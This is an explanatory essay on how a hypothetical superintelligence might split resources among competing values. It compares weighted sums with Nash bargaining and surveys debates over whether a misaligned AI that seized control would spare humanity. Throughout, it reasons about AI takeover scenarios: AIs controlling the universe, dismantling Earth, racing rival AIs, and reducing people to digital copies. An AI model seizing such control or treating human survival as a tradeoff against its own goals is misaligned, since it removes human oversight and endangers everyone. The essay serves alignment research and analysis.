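# How a superintelligence would divide resources among its own competing values: weighted sums and internal bargaining

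## One mind, several values and a single stock of resources

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds human ability at nearly every task. Although writers often imagine it with one goal, a long and messy training process may give it several values, and concern for human welfare could be a minor one. If the system came to control most of the matter and energy within reach, the share it gave to people would depend on how much it cared about them and on how it combined its values into one decision. Two procedures that both look reasonable give very different results. Maximizing a weighted sum of the values usually leaves a minor value with nothing, while bargaining among the values gives it a share in proportion to its importance.

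### What a utility function is

The standard tool for describing what an agent wants is the utility function, which the AI Safety Book's *Utility Functions* defines as a mathematical representation of preferences. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual construction, which starts from comparisons between outcomes. The comparisons are complete if, for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. They are transitive if an agent that prefers A to B, and B to C, also prefers A to C. When both conditions hold, one can give every outcome a number U such that U(A) > U(B) exactly when the agent prefers A to B. As long as no outcome involves risk, only the order of these numbers matters, so scores of 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C describe the same preferences as 100, 2 and 1.

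The gaps between the scores matter when the agent faces risk. Suppose it must choose between B for certain and a coin flip that yields A or C. An agent that maximizes expected utility values a gamble at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. If A, B and C score 3, 2 and 1, the coin flip is worth 2 and the agent is indifferent. If they score 100, 2 and 1, the coin flip is worth 50.5 and the agent gambles. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that any agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms chooses as though it were maximizing expected utility. The zero point and unit of the utility scale remain arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. "A weight of 0.1" on some value therefore has no definite meaning until someone fixes the units for scoring that value.

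In modern theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, preference is the basic notion and utility is derived from it. The formalism does not specify what an agent should want, and it is unrelated to the moral philosophy of utilitarianism. Arbital's *Utility function*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, says that an agent can behave consistently with a utility function without representing one internally. So an AI that computes a single number for every plan and one whose inner parts compete to determine its plans might in principle fit the same function over the same set of choices.

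Utility functions already describe the preferences of today's language models fairly well. Mazeika and colleagues drew pairs from 500 written outcomes, asked 23 models which outcome in each pair they preferred, and fitted utilities to the answers. In the largest models, the chance that preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) fell below 1 percent.

It is unclear whether the fitted numbers represent values. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first reproduced the finding in seven models, where a single ranking for each model and topic predicted about 94 percent of the choices held back from the fitting. They then gave the models writing and translation tasks, framed as a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their piece won. Blind judges preferred the piece written for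 a highly ranked outcome over one written for a low-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Simply urging the models to do well produced the better piece 76.8 percent of the time, so they had room to improve. The experiment tested only effort on short texts and does not rule out that the rankings guide other behavior. Still, a consistent ranking in a questionnaire is weak evidence of what a system would do with real power, and even weaker evidence of how its several values would combine.

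### Why values conflict

An agent holds several values when it judges outcomes by more than one standard and none of these standards is merely a means to another. An AI might care about proving theorems, building enormous computers for their own sake, and people living well. If it wanted the computers only to prove theorems, they would not count as a separate value. Each value can have its own utility function. Often the same action serves all of them, such as designing a better solar panel. They conflict when they require the same resources. A tonne of rock used to build a computer cannot also be used to build a habitat, and the same is true of the energy needed to run them.

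This competition would remain despite the size of the universe, as the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt explains in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). An AI in full control would probably expand its industry very fast, and that expansion could boil the oceans or dismantle the planet for material. Keeping people alive through it would slow the expansion, probably by less than a month. Greenblatt estimates that this delay would lose well under one billionth of the resources that AIs could eventually reach. Keeping people only as digital copies might lose closer to a trillionth.

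Eliezer Yudkowsky is far more pessimistic but starts from a similar number. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), he calculates that an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose about 4.5 parts in ten billion of its energy by leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight. He compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77.18 out of $170 billion, and notes that Arnault would refuse. A commenter on Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) guesses that killing everyone would give an AI between a trillionth and a billionth more resources.

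These writers agree that sparing humanity would take only a small share of a superintelligence's resources. They disagree sharply about what would happen to humanity because they disagree about whether a superintelligence that cared slightly about humans would give up that share. The Arnault comparison does not settle this, because he could refuse to hand over $77 out of complete indifference to the person asking, or because he feels mild goodwill but prefers every other use of the money.

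### The running example

In a simple case, an AI controls a single stock of resources of size 1, which it can divide in any way it likes. Part of its values concerns human welfare. This part, the human term, has a weight of w = 0.1, meaning that it counts for a tenth in the AI's overall decision. All the other values together have a weight of 0.9 and behave as a single value. A share x of the stock goes to human ends, and the remaining 1 − x goes to everything else. Each side's score equals the fraction of the stock it receives, so the last unit of resources adds as much to the score as the first.

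The description so far does not determine x. Doing so also requires an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns several values into one decision.

- If the AI multiplies each score by its weight, adds the results and picks the division with the highest total (a weighted sum), then x = 0, since every unit counts for 0.9 in other uses and only 0.1 in human ones.
- If the two sides settle the matter as bargainers whose influence matches their weights, and neither gets anything without an agreement, then the standard solution from bargaining theory gives x = 0.1, or 10 percent.

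The AI cares about people equally in both cases. The two rules also give different results at weights far smaller than a tenth, which are the weights people in this debate usually have in mind. If the human term has a weight of one millionth, the weighted sum still gives it nothing, while the bargain gives it one millionth of the resources. That is a thousand times the one billionth that Greenblatt treats as an upper estimate of the share of resources needed to preserve Earth. If a superintelligence would care about people only very slightly, the choice of rule could therefore decide whether they live.

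### Where the question came from

The problem grew out of an argument about whether a misaligned AI would kill everyone. In 2023 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied to an essay in which Soares had argued that an AI would not come to care about others by default. Christiano used "kindness" to mean an agent's concern that whatever weak beings happen to exist get what they want. He suggested measuring it by how much of its resources the agent would use to help them, or by how much weight it gives that part of its preferences relative to the rest. If the agent resembles an "economy of subagents", the measure could be the fraction of subagents that are kind, or that were kind before they bargained with the others.

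Christiano offered these informally as ways to describe one quantity, but they give different answers in the running example. The weight on the human term and the fraction of kind subagents are both 0.1, yet the spending is 10 percent under the bargain and zero under the weighted sum. Talk of an economy suggests parties with their own budgets, so it leans towards the 10 percent answer.

A reader raised this objection in the comments under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, calling it a fallacy to assume that an AI that cares slightly about something will give it a small percentage of its resources. The reader's example was someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05, and who just eats peaches rather than devoting 1 percent of the pantry to apples. And a billionth of the reachable universe may still be a galaxy, with a hundred billion stars that the AI's other values could use.

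Greenblatt answered that by slight caring he had instead meant being willing to give up between a billionth and a trillionth of one's resources. He distinguished between people who would spend a fixed fraction of their wealth on a cause, however rich they turned out to be, and people who would give up only a certain absolute amount of other value for it. The reader replied that fixed-fraction caring suits some human behavior and "parliaments of subagents", but is "a bad fit for generic RL agents", meaning systems trained by reinforcement learning to maximize a reward. Another commenter thought that caring in fractions would damage an advanced mind's general abilities too much for the habit to survive.

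Greenblatt's definition does avoid the charge of fallacy. But if "slight caring" means a willingness to spend a billionth of one's resources, the spending follows from the definition, and the claim that AIs would care in that way still needs an argument. The peach example shows what happens to an agent that adds up value and has no taste for variety, but the dispute is about whether a superintelligence would be such an agent.

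### Weight, rule and aim

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from mixing up three questions. How much weight does the superintelligence give to its value concerning humans? Which rule combines that value with its others? And does that value really match what people want?

A single probability may not show whether someone doubts the weight an AI would give to human survival or the rule it would use to divide its resources. In the same comment thread, Greenblatt estimated a chance of about 35 percent that AIs which take over would intrinsically care enough about keeping humans alive to spend more than one ten-billionth of their resources on it. Someone could give a much lower figure because they think AIs will have no concern for people at all. Someone else could be sure that the concern will exist and still give the same low figure, because they expect the AI to add up its values and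 give everything to the largest. To change their minds, the first person would need evidence about what training instills, and the second would need evidence about how a mature system makes decisions.

The human term could also have the wrong aim, whatever its weight. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI with some humanlike values is not the same as an AI with the full set of human values at a low weight. They grant for the sake of argument that an AI might spend a millionth or a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want", and then list ways for this to go wrong. The AI might grant any wish within a small budget, until somebody wishes for humanity's destruction. Or it might count nearly all living things as people and build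 a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. In the running example, with a weight of 0.1 and a bargaining rule, that last value would receive its full 10 percent, but people would get none of it, even with a larger weight or a more generous rule.

A term can also concern people and still require very few resources. One commenter on Redwood Research's site imagined an AI that counts each killing as a loss of one unit, a star in human hands as a gain of 10 and a star in its own hands as a gain of 1,000. This AI would accept a slower expansion to avoid killing eight billion people, but would then give them only what they needed to stay alive and perhaps be happy. Christiano and Soares mainly disagree about whether the human term in a real AI's values would aim at something good, and a generous share of resources for that term would not settle the question.

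The running example also assumes that the AI has a fixed set of values with fixed weights. Shard theory, a hypothesis about how training shapes the values of people and AI systems, instead describes values as a collection of "shards", learned influences on decisions that are active in some contexts and inactive in others. A shard for concern about people might strongly influence the AI's decisions while it is talking to someone and have no effect while it is planning a mine on a distant moon. For such a system, there may be no single number to use in place of 0.1.

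## Maximizing a weighted sum: when the smaller value gets nothing and when it does not

Some AIs may have no fixed weight for people, but the arithmetic is easiest for one that does. In the running example, where the weight is a tenth, a few lines of algebra show why maximizing a weighted sum gives people nothing. The result depends heavily on how each value responds to further resources. Under other assumptions about that response, people can get a quarter of everything, or a billionth, at the same weight.

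### Why the best division is at the edge

With a weight of w on the human term and a share of x for people, the total score V is

V = wx + (1 − w)(1 − x) = (1 − w) + (2w − 1)x.

This is a straight line in x with slope 2w − 1. When w is below one half, the slope is negative, so every unit that goes to people lowers the total and the best choice is x = 0. When w is above one half, the best choice is x = 1. With w = 0.1, V = 0.9 − 0.8x, so an AI that gives people nothing scores 0.9, while one that gives them a tenth of the stock scores 0.82.

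Economists call an optimum at the end of the range a corner solution. Oddly, the share does not grow gradually with the weight. An AI with a weight of 0.4 on its human term cares four times as much about people as the AI in the example, but still gives them nothing. Their share jumps from nothing to everything as the weight rises from 0.49 to 0.51.

Even at a low weight, the human term affects choices where helping people takes little from the other values. With weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the AI accepts a loss to its other values whenever the human score rises by more than nine times as much. It would move a mine away from a town if another site were nearly as good. People get a share under this weighted sum only when a choice meets that nine-to-one test. No choice meets it in the simple example, because each unit for people reduces the other side's share by exactly one unit.

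The derivation also assumes that the AI always picks the best option. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* considered an AI that only picks better options more often, with the probability of choosing an option proportional to the exponential of its value. Suppose the AI decides the fate of each galaxy separately, and values a galaxy at 0.9 in other uses and 0.1 in human ones. At one setting of the randomness, people would get about 31 percent of the galaxies. But putting a galaxy to use takes many steps, and the AI can change its mind at each one. If building anything requires ten consistent choices in a row, the human share drops to about 0.03 percent. Randomness in the AI's choices therefore does little for people once the AI can carry out long projects.

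### Many small rivals

The example treats everything else the AI cares about as a single value with a weight of 0.9. Suppose there are many separate values, with weights w₁, w₂ and so on, and each is scored by the fraction of the stock it receives, x₁, x₂ and so on. The total is then w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where the fractions add up to 1. This total is an average of the weights, so it cannot exceed the largest one. The AI does best by giving everything to the value with the largest weight.

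This can work in people's favor. Suppose the term for people has a weight of 0.10 and eighteen unrelated terms have weights of 0.05 each. People get the whole stock, even though the other terms make up 90 percent of the total weight, because each unit adds more to the sum when it goes to people than when it goes to any other term.

That result fails if one use of resources serves several rivals at once. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) gives the example of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, although the two projects would still compete if energy ran short. If a single kind of machine fully served three of the eighteen rivals, each unit of resources used on it would add 0.15 to the weighted sum, and people would get nothing. People would also get nothing if a machine served all eighteen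 and gave each of them more than a ninth of what a dedicated machine could.

So the number of rival values matters less than how much they overlap. Eighteen values that would all be served by enormous computers would act almost like a single value with a weight of 0.9. If each value needed a different physical arrangement, one with only slightly more weight than the others could get the resources.

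People could also benefit from overlap directly. *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses the term "hybrid goods" for things that serve two sets of values at once. If one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they might agree on a society whose members have both. In the running example, a use of resources that served people perfectly would win if it kept more than eight ninths of the value the AI could otherwise get. A computer that doubled as a good home for people would therefore have to be nearly as good a computer as any other. But Forethought doubts that hybrid goods exist for values that are linear in resources, because the best use of a galaxy under each value is probably very specific, and a compromise between two such designs is likely to serve both values poorly.

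### The units behind a weight

All these results depend on how the scores are scaled. If one multiplies the human score by 10 and leaves the weights alone, the total becomes

V = 0.1 × 10x + 0.9(1 − x) = 0.9 + 0.1x,

and people get everything. The new formula describes a different AI, but a description that mentioned only the weights 0.1 and 0.9 would fit both.

The running example uses a natural convention, in which each side scores 1 when it has the entire stock. Forethought's *Better Futures*, a series of essays on how good the long-term future could be, examines a similar convention for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. It sets extinction at 0 and the best achievable future at 1 on every theory, then averages the scores. The result depends on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realize that the part of the universe that people could affect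 was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone using this convention who learned of the discovery would have to give any theory without an upper limit on value less than a billionth of its previous influence when judging the same modest options. Forethought calls this absurd and prefers to scale the theories so that their scores vary equally widely.

The same difficulty affects claims that an AI would surely give people "a weight of at least one millionth". An AI might be willing to give up one galaxy's worth of its other goals to keep humanity alive, but no more. If it could reach a thousand galaxies, the weight on keeping humanity alive would be about one thousandth. Forethought estimates that 20 billion galaxies are within reach, which would make the weight one in 20 billion, even though the AI's attitude to people is the same. A large universe makes people safer only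 if the AI cares about them in Greenblatt's other sense and would spend a fixed fraction of all available resources on them.

### Giving to one charity

Human donors face a similar problem, and one well-known piece of advice to them amounts to a corner solution. In 1997 the economist Steven Landsburg argued in *Slate* that people should give all their charitable money to the single cause they think best. *Philanthropic diversification*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the reasoning. If a donor's first dollar does the most good at a certain charity, the second dollar probably does too, and so on until the money runs out. Landsburg contrasted charity with leisure. Two hours of golf meet much of a person's need for exercise, so it makes sense to do something else afterwards. A hundred dollars makes no visible difference to the number of starving children, so the case for giving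 the first hundred applies equally to the next.

*The one charity theorem* assumes that utility depends smoothly on the amounts x₁, x₂, … that a donor gives to each charity. If the total donation is small, utility is approximately its starting value plus the sum of each xᵢ times the rate at which money given to that charity raises utility. This approximation is linear, so the whole donation should go to the charity with the highest rate, except in an exact tie, which almost never occurs.

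The approximation works because the donor is small compared with the problem, but a superintelligence that controlled everything within reach would not be small. *Philanthropic diversification* lists very large donations, and donations to very small charities, as exceptions, because returns fall as the money comes in. Someone who could end hunger with a tenth of their fortune should do so and then spend the rest on something else. The charity argument therefore does not establish that a superintelligence would give everything to one value, which would require its values to stay linear across all the resources it controls.

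Salmon complained in *On giving to charity* that Landsburg's argument treats the total donation as fixed, when nobody he knows gives that way. A person may give more in total when a second charity asks. This objection has less force for an AI that is deciding how to use all the matter and energy it will ever have, because it has nothing left to add to the total.

Landsburg also proposed a test. Suppose you plan to give $100 to the aid agency CARE today and $100 to a cancer charity tomorrow, and then learn that a friend is giving $100 to CARE. If you cared only about results, your friend's gift should be as good a reason as your own to move on to the cancer charity. Landsburg expected that most people would not change their plans, and concluded that they partly want to have given something themselves. A modest gift satisfies that motive, however much hunger remains. An AI could similarly value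 having treated people decently, rather than the total amount of human welfare in the universe. It would be unlikely to devote a tenth of all galaxies to that value, but it could give high priority to the first small share of resources that served it.

### Diminishing returns

A value has diminishing returns when each further unit of resources adds less to its score than the one before. Economists often use the formula

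score = x^(1−k)/(1 − k),

where k sets how fast the returns fall. At k = 0 the score is linear. At k = 1 the formula breaks down and the natural logarithm of x takes its place. Each time a side's resources double, the value of its next unit shrinks by a factor of 2^k, so it halves at k = 1 and falls to a quarter at k = 2.

Suppose both sides have scores of this kind with the same k. The AI keeps moving resources towards people until one more unit would add equally to the total on either side. At that point w/x^k = (1 − w)/(1 − x)^k, which rearranges to

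x/(1 − x) = (w/(1 − w))^(1/k).

With w = 0.1, w/(1 − w) is 1/9. At k = 1/2 the exponent is 2, so x/(1 − x) = 1/81 and people get 1/82 of the resources.

| k | Value of the next unit after resources double | Human share at w = 0.1 | Human share at w = one millionth |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 (almost linear) | almost unchanged | about 0 | about 0 |
| 1/10 | 7 percent lower | 3 ten-billionths | about 10⁻⁶⁰ |
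| 1/2 | 29 percent lower | 1.2 percent | one trillionth |
| 1 (logarithm) | half | 10 percent | one millionth |
| 2 | a quarter | 25 percent | 0.1 percent |

At k = 1, people's share equals their weight, and maximizing the weighted sum of logarithms is the same as maximizing the product used in Nash bargaining. With faster diminishing returns, people get more than their weight, and their share approaches one half as k grows, however small the weight is. Even at k = 1/10, where the curve is almost straight, a weight of a tenth gets people about 3 parts in ten billion, slightly less than the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth. If the weight is one millionth, the curve must bend much more, with k = 1/2, for people to get the trillionth that Greenblatt thinks might be enough to keep them as digital copies.

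With these formulas, any value with positive weight gets some resources whenever k is above 0, because the worth per unit grows without limit as the amount a value receives approaches zero. Other curves with diminishing returns don't guarantee this. Suppose the worth of a unit falls steadily from 1 for the first to 1/2 for the last. The first unit for people would add 0.1 to the total, while the last unit in other uses would add 0.45, so the AI would give people nothing. People would get something only if the last unit in other uses were worth less than a ninth as much as the first unit for people, before weighting.

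The table also assumes that returns diminish equally fast for both values. If they don't, the split depends on the size of the stock, and as the stock grows, the value whose returns fall more slowly takes nearly all of it. *Convergence and Compromise* considers this as a reason for optimism about very rich humans. Most people want comfort for themselves, which has sharply diminishing returns, and also want to do some good, which has slowly diminishing returns. With enough wealth, even a weak wish to do good would absorb most of their spending. But the paper also notes that selfish wants can be linear, since someone might want ever more galaxies as collector's items, and this weakens the argument. The world's billionaires have about $16 trillion and give away roughly $50 billion a year, about 6 percent of what they would earn at a 5 percent return.

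The same reasoning could work against a human term in an AI's values. Suppose the human term has k = 1 and the AI's other values have k = 1/2. If people start with a small share, the amount they receive grows only as the square root of the total. If the AI's resources grew by a factor of a trillion, people would get a million times more, but their share would fall to a millionth of what it was. They would be very rich by present standards but would own almost none of the universe.

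### Whether values stay linear at cosmic scale

*Better Futures* gives a reason to expect some values to be linear in resources. If the value of what happens in one galaxy does not depend on what happens in any other, twice as many galaxies can hold twice as much value. An AI that valued enormous computers for their own sake might well have linear values, but one that valued new theorems might not, because it could prove the most interesting ones first and then gain less from each additional galaxy.

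Even a value with an upper limit can be linear in practice. Suppose an AI's value has a limit that applies to the whole universe, including whatever distant civilizations have built. The universe is probably far larger than the part anyone on Earth can reach, and it may be infinite, so the AI can change the total amount of what it values only slightly. Almost any smooth curve is close to straight over such a small range. Even an AI that owned 20 billion galaxies would therefore be in the position of a small donor, and the one-charity argument would apply to it.

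Something similar happens with values that do not add up welfare. Tarsney and Thomas (2022), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, distinguish additive views, on which the value of a world is the sum of what each being contributes, from non-additive views such as average utilitarianism. Suppose an AI wants the average welfare of all beings to be high. If N beings elsewhere have an average welfare of a, and the AI creates n more with a welfare of b, the average changes by n(b − a)/(N + n). As long as n is much smaller than N, this change is almost exactly proportional to n, so the AI would act as though it were maximizing a sum.

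This argument works only when distant beings count towards the same total as nearby ones. If the human term concerns the eight billion people alive now, nothing aliens do affects its score, and the AI can actually reach the limit on how well those people can live. The argument also doesn't apply to an AI that cares about the difference its own actions make. Forethought objects to moral views of this kind because they can favor one option even when another is at least as likely to reach any given level of total value. This is a serious objection to a moral theory, but an AI that simply had such a value might not see it as a fault.

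*Better Futures* also mentions ways a linear value could have diminishing returns in practice. An agent trying to maximize value might look for a way to create an infinite amount of it. It would try the most promising methods first, so each further galaxy spent on the search would add less to the chance of success. It might also trade with other civilizations, starting with the best partners. These possibilities are speculative, and the freed resources would go to whatever the AI valued next, which might not be people.

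Yudkowsky argues that at least one of a superintelligence's values would almost certainly give it a reason to want more of everything. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, he imagines an AI whose training gives it a utility function with a hundred pieces. Limiting a piece in space, time and effort takes extra machinery, so he expects at least one to lack such limits. A little more energy could always raise that piece's score slightly, which is enough to make the AI want to enclose the whole Sun. Grace points out that a utility maximizer might be easy to satisfy or might care only about the near future. But this would protect the Sun from Yudkowsky's AI only if all hundred pieces were like that.

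Yudkowsky's argument makes it likely that an AI would find a use for the last unit of sunlight, but it doesn't show that values with limited needs would get nothing. If one value can absorb any amount of resources and another needs very little, an AI maximizing a weighted sum may satisfy the second before giving the rest to the first. Yudkowsky's essay is aimed at people who expect an AI to spare Earth without caring about it at all, and he accepts that an AI would give up resources for something it wanted.

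### When people need very little

Let s be the fraction of all resources that fully satisfies the human term. The term's score rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as people's share goes from 0 to s, and further resources add nothing. The other values still have a linear score. Below s, each extra unit for people adds w/s to the total and takes away 1 − w. The AI therefore satisfies the human term in full if w/s is greater than 1 − w, which is the same as

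w > s/(1 + s).

If the weight is below this threshold, people get nothing. If people need half of all resources, the weight must be above one third. When s is very small, the threshold is almost exactly s, so a need for 1 percent of resources requires a weight of about 1 percent. With a weight of 0.1, people get all they need as long as they need less than a ninth of all resources.

In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a trillionth and a billionth more resources. Like Greenblatt, he thought that most of what an AI would lose by sparing people would come from delay, perhaps a month of it. The energy in the biosphere would be negligible by comparison. So would the resources spent guarding against human resistance, at least for a very powerful AI. Another commenter added that even several superintelligent guards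 for each person would use little energy compared with what people's bodies need. Yudkowsky puts that need at 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts for humanity, about five millionths of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

If s is one billionth, a weight of 0.1 is about a hundred million times the threshold, and a weight of one millionth is a thousand times the threshold. This is the strongest argument for survival under a weighted sum, since it requires neither bargaining nor diminishing returns in the AI's other values. Christiano argued that most societies would pay much more than a trillionth of humanity's resources, about $100 a year, to protect the environment, to help aliens or to respect gods in whom they do not believe. With so few resources at stake, he argued, even a tiny preference about humans should matter more than the resources gained by killing them. He added that a tiny preference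 for people's deaths could be decisive for the same reason.

The survivors' share would not be proportional to the AI's concern for them. With s at one billionth, an AI with a human term of 0.1 gives people one billionth of the resources, and so does an AI with a human term of 0.4. In a bargain, the first AI would give them up to 10 percent, if they could use that much.

An AI that maximizes a weighted sum also evaluates each improvement separately. Suppose that keeping people as digital copies takes a trillionth of all resources and achieves nine tenths of the human score, while preserving Earth takes a billionth and achieves the rest. The copies are worth making at any weight above roughly a trillionth. Preserving Earth as well requires a weight above one hundred-millionth, because the AI would use nearly a billionth of all resources to gain the last tenth of the score. An AI with a weight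 between those figures would scan everyone and dismantle the planet. How many people would call that survival is a separate question, as is whether a trained AI's values would include a term for living people at all.

In the threshold formula, a weight of one billionth means that the AI would give up about a billionth of everything else it could ever achieve. The AI that would sacrifice at most one galaxy has a weight of one in 20 billion on this scale. It would refuse to save people if that took a billionth of its resources, or 20 galaxies, but would agree if it took a trillionth, or a fiftieth of a galaxy. Christiano's range is wide enough that the same AI could refuse or agree.

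If the AI is impatient, sparing humans could require it to give up much more. Greenblatt lists impatience as one reason why a small motivation to spare them might not be enough. Even a mild discount rate of 1 percent a year would make a month's delay a loss of about one part in 1,200 of everything the AI cared about. A human term of 0.1 could still outweigh that loss, but a term of one millionth could not. The AI might avoid the delay by starting its expansion on the Moon and the asteroids, or by freezing people and reviving them later.

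Rivalry between AIs could have the same effect. A few days' delay hardly changes what a single AI in full control ends up with, but if several AIs are fighting for control, it could decide which of them gets most of the universe. Christiano thought this was the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. As a group, the AIs would still lose very little by sparing people, so all of them that cared even slightly about humans would benefit from an agreement to slow down together. Without an agreement, each AI could lose so much by delaying that sparing people would be worthwhile only if the human term in its weighted sum were large.

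### Resources that suit people better

So far every unit of resources has been equally useful to both sides. In reality a temperate planet with oceans may be ideal for people and unremarkable as raw material. Suppose a resource adds p to the human score if people get it and q to the other score if they do not. The AI gives it to people when wp is greater than (1 − w)q, or in other words when

p/q > (1 − w)/w.

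With w = 0.1, the right-hand side is 9. The AI then allocates each resource separately and gives people whatever they can use more than nine times as productively as the AI could for its other value. With w at one millionth, people would have to be about a million times as productive. People may still get a share even if both values are linear, because the weighted sum is maximized by giving all of each kind of resource to one value or the other, and the choice can differ between kinds.

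Earth looks like an obvious candidate, because people already live there and other rock would be about as useful for building computers. *Convergence and Compromise* makes a similar observation about trade between human groups, some of which might particularly value our own solar system while others would be just as happy with distant galaxies. But leaving Earth alone would delay the AI's expansion, and the other values would lose far more from that delay than from going without the planet's rock. If the delay lowers the other values' total score by a billionth, Earth must supply more than nine billionths of the highest possible human score for leaving it alone to raise the weighted sum.

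A term that counts good human lives would not meet this condition. *Better Futures* puts the number of stars within reach at about 10²². If each could support as many good lives as Earth does now, Earth would supply one part in 10²² of the possible total. That is too little by a factor of about 90 trillion, or 90 billion at Christiano's lower estimate of what the AI would give up. People use only a few millionths of the sunlight that reaches them, so even an AI that gave Earth to "human ends" of this kind would have reason to replace the people living there with a denser population.

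Earth easily qualifies if the term gives special importance to people who already exist, because none of them live around the other 10²² stars and the term's full score may depend on what happens on this one planet. Greenblatt also thinks this special importance is what would save people, since an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to favor humans for having used some of it first. He notes that even fairly utilitarian people would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* suggested that AIs trained on human culture might learn to respect the boundaries of existing beings. Such an AI would leave existing humans alone, even though it would not create humans if there were none.

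Yudkowsky denies that Earth is especially productive in human hands, because people could not use its sunlight to make goods that a superintelligence would want more than what it could make with the same light. That is a good reason to doubt that humans could buy their safety through trade. It does not apply to an AI that values the people themselves, among other things, because using sunlight to keep them alive then produces something the AI values.

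The AI may have other small values that concern Earth in particular. The commenter who objected to Greenblatt's reasoning listed several things an AI might want to do with the planet, such as saving its ecosystem, making it beautiful or filling it with intelligent life, and some of these could involve killing everyone. Using Earth for any one of them might add more to the weighted sum than using it for the AI's main goals, just as using it for humans might. The AI would then choose whichever use added most. Greenblatt replied that keeping people alive would take few resources, even if the AI did something that destroyed Earth. If the human term depends only on people's survival, they could lose the planet and still live in a shelter or a habitat elsewhere.

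## Nash bargaining between values: where the proportional share comes from

Unlike a weighted sum, a bargain among an AI's values can give people a share in proportion to the human term's weight, even if every value is linear in resources. Bargaining theory, a branch of game theory, starts from what each party would get without an agreement and describes how the parties would divide the gains from one. The proportional share depends on assumptions about how much influence each value has in the bargain and what would happen without one. Changing these assumptions can give people half of everything, or nothing.

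### The product of the gains

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) considers two people who can cooperate to their mutual benefit in more than one way. Each possible agreement gives them a pair of utilities, and the fallback point is the pair they get if they do not cooperate. The Pareto frontier is the set of agreements where neither person can gain unless the other loses. In the running example, every division that uses the whole stock is on the frontier, including the two that give everything to one side.

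Nash's solution is the agreement that maximizes the product of the two gains over the fallback point,

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂),

where u₁ and u₂ are the parties' utilities under the agreement and d₁ and d₂ are their utilities without one.

In one of Nash's examples, Bill and Jack can swap belongings but have no money. The swap that maximises the product of their gains gives Bill a pen, a toy and a knife in return for a book, a whip, a ball and a bat. Bill gains 12 units and Jack gains 5, so the product is 60. Bill values the ball at 2 and Jack values it at 1, so if Bill kept it, their gains would be 14 and 4. That would raise the sum from 17 to 18 but lower the product to 56. Compared with maximising the sum, the product rule favours whoever is gaining less. It also never leaves one party with no gain when both could gain, since the product would then be zero.

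Nash proved that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions:

- Changing the units of one party's utility does not change the agreement.
- No available agreement would be better for both parties.
- If the parties' positions are interchangeable, they gain equally. Nash took this to express equal bargaining skill.
- If the parties would choose some agreement from a large set of options, they would still choose it after some of the other options became unavailable. This condition is known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

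The proof measures gains in units that give each party a gain of 1 from the agreement with the highest product. No other agreement can have gains that add up to more than 2, because a lottery between it and the first agreement would have a higher product, and Nash counted lotteries as possible agreements. All the options therefore fit inside a square that is symmetric between the parties and has one side along the line where the gains add up to 2. If everything in the square were available, the second and third conditions would select a gain of 1 each. By the fourth condition, that selection stays the same when the unavailable options are removed.

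The fourth condition has drawn the most criticism. The game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa suggested in 1957 that a change in the most one party could hope for might reasonably change the agreement. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that a different set of four axioms leads to a different unique solution, in which each party gets the same fraction of the largest gain it could have hoped for. A third rule, the egalitarian solution, gives the parties equal gains, which makes sense only if their units are comparable.

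In the running example, with a fallback of zero for both sides, all three rules give people half of the stock. Nash's product x(1 − x) is highest at x = 1/2. The egalitarian rule requires x = 1 − x, and so does the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, because each side could gain at most the whole stock. The rules can differ in other cases. If people had no use for more than half of the stock, Nash's rule would still give them half, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would give them a third, so that each side got two thirds of its maximum gain. None of the three rules uses the human term's weight of a tenth.

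### What could set the exponents

The weighted version of Nash's solution drops the condition about equal gains and raises each gain to the power of that party's weight. With a fallback of zero for both sides, it picks the x that maximizes

x^w (1 − x)^(1−w).

The same x maximizes the logarithm of this expression, w ln x + (1 − w) ln(1 − x). A small increase in x raises the first term at the rate w/x and lowers the second at the rate (1 − w)/(1 − x). At the best division these rates are equal, so w(1 − x) = (1 − w)x, and therefore x = w. With w = 0.1, people get a tenth. The share is proportional because of the exponents, so justifying it this way requires a good reason for choosing them.

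An exponent of 0.1 also has a definite meaning without any choice of units, unlike a weight in a sum. Multiplying the human score by 10 moved the weighted sum from giving people nothing to giving them everything. In the product, it multiplies the value of every option by the same number, 10^w, so the best division does not change. But an exponent measures influence in a bargain, so one cannot infer it from an AI's trade-offs. Even if an AI were willing to give up one galaxy of its own projects for nine galaxies of human ones, that exchange rate would not determine the exponent on its human term.

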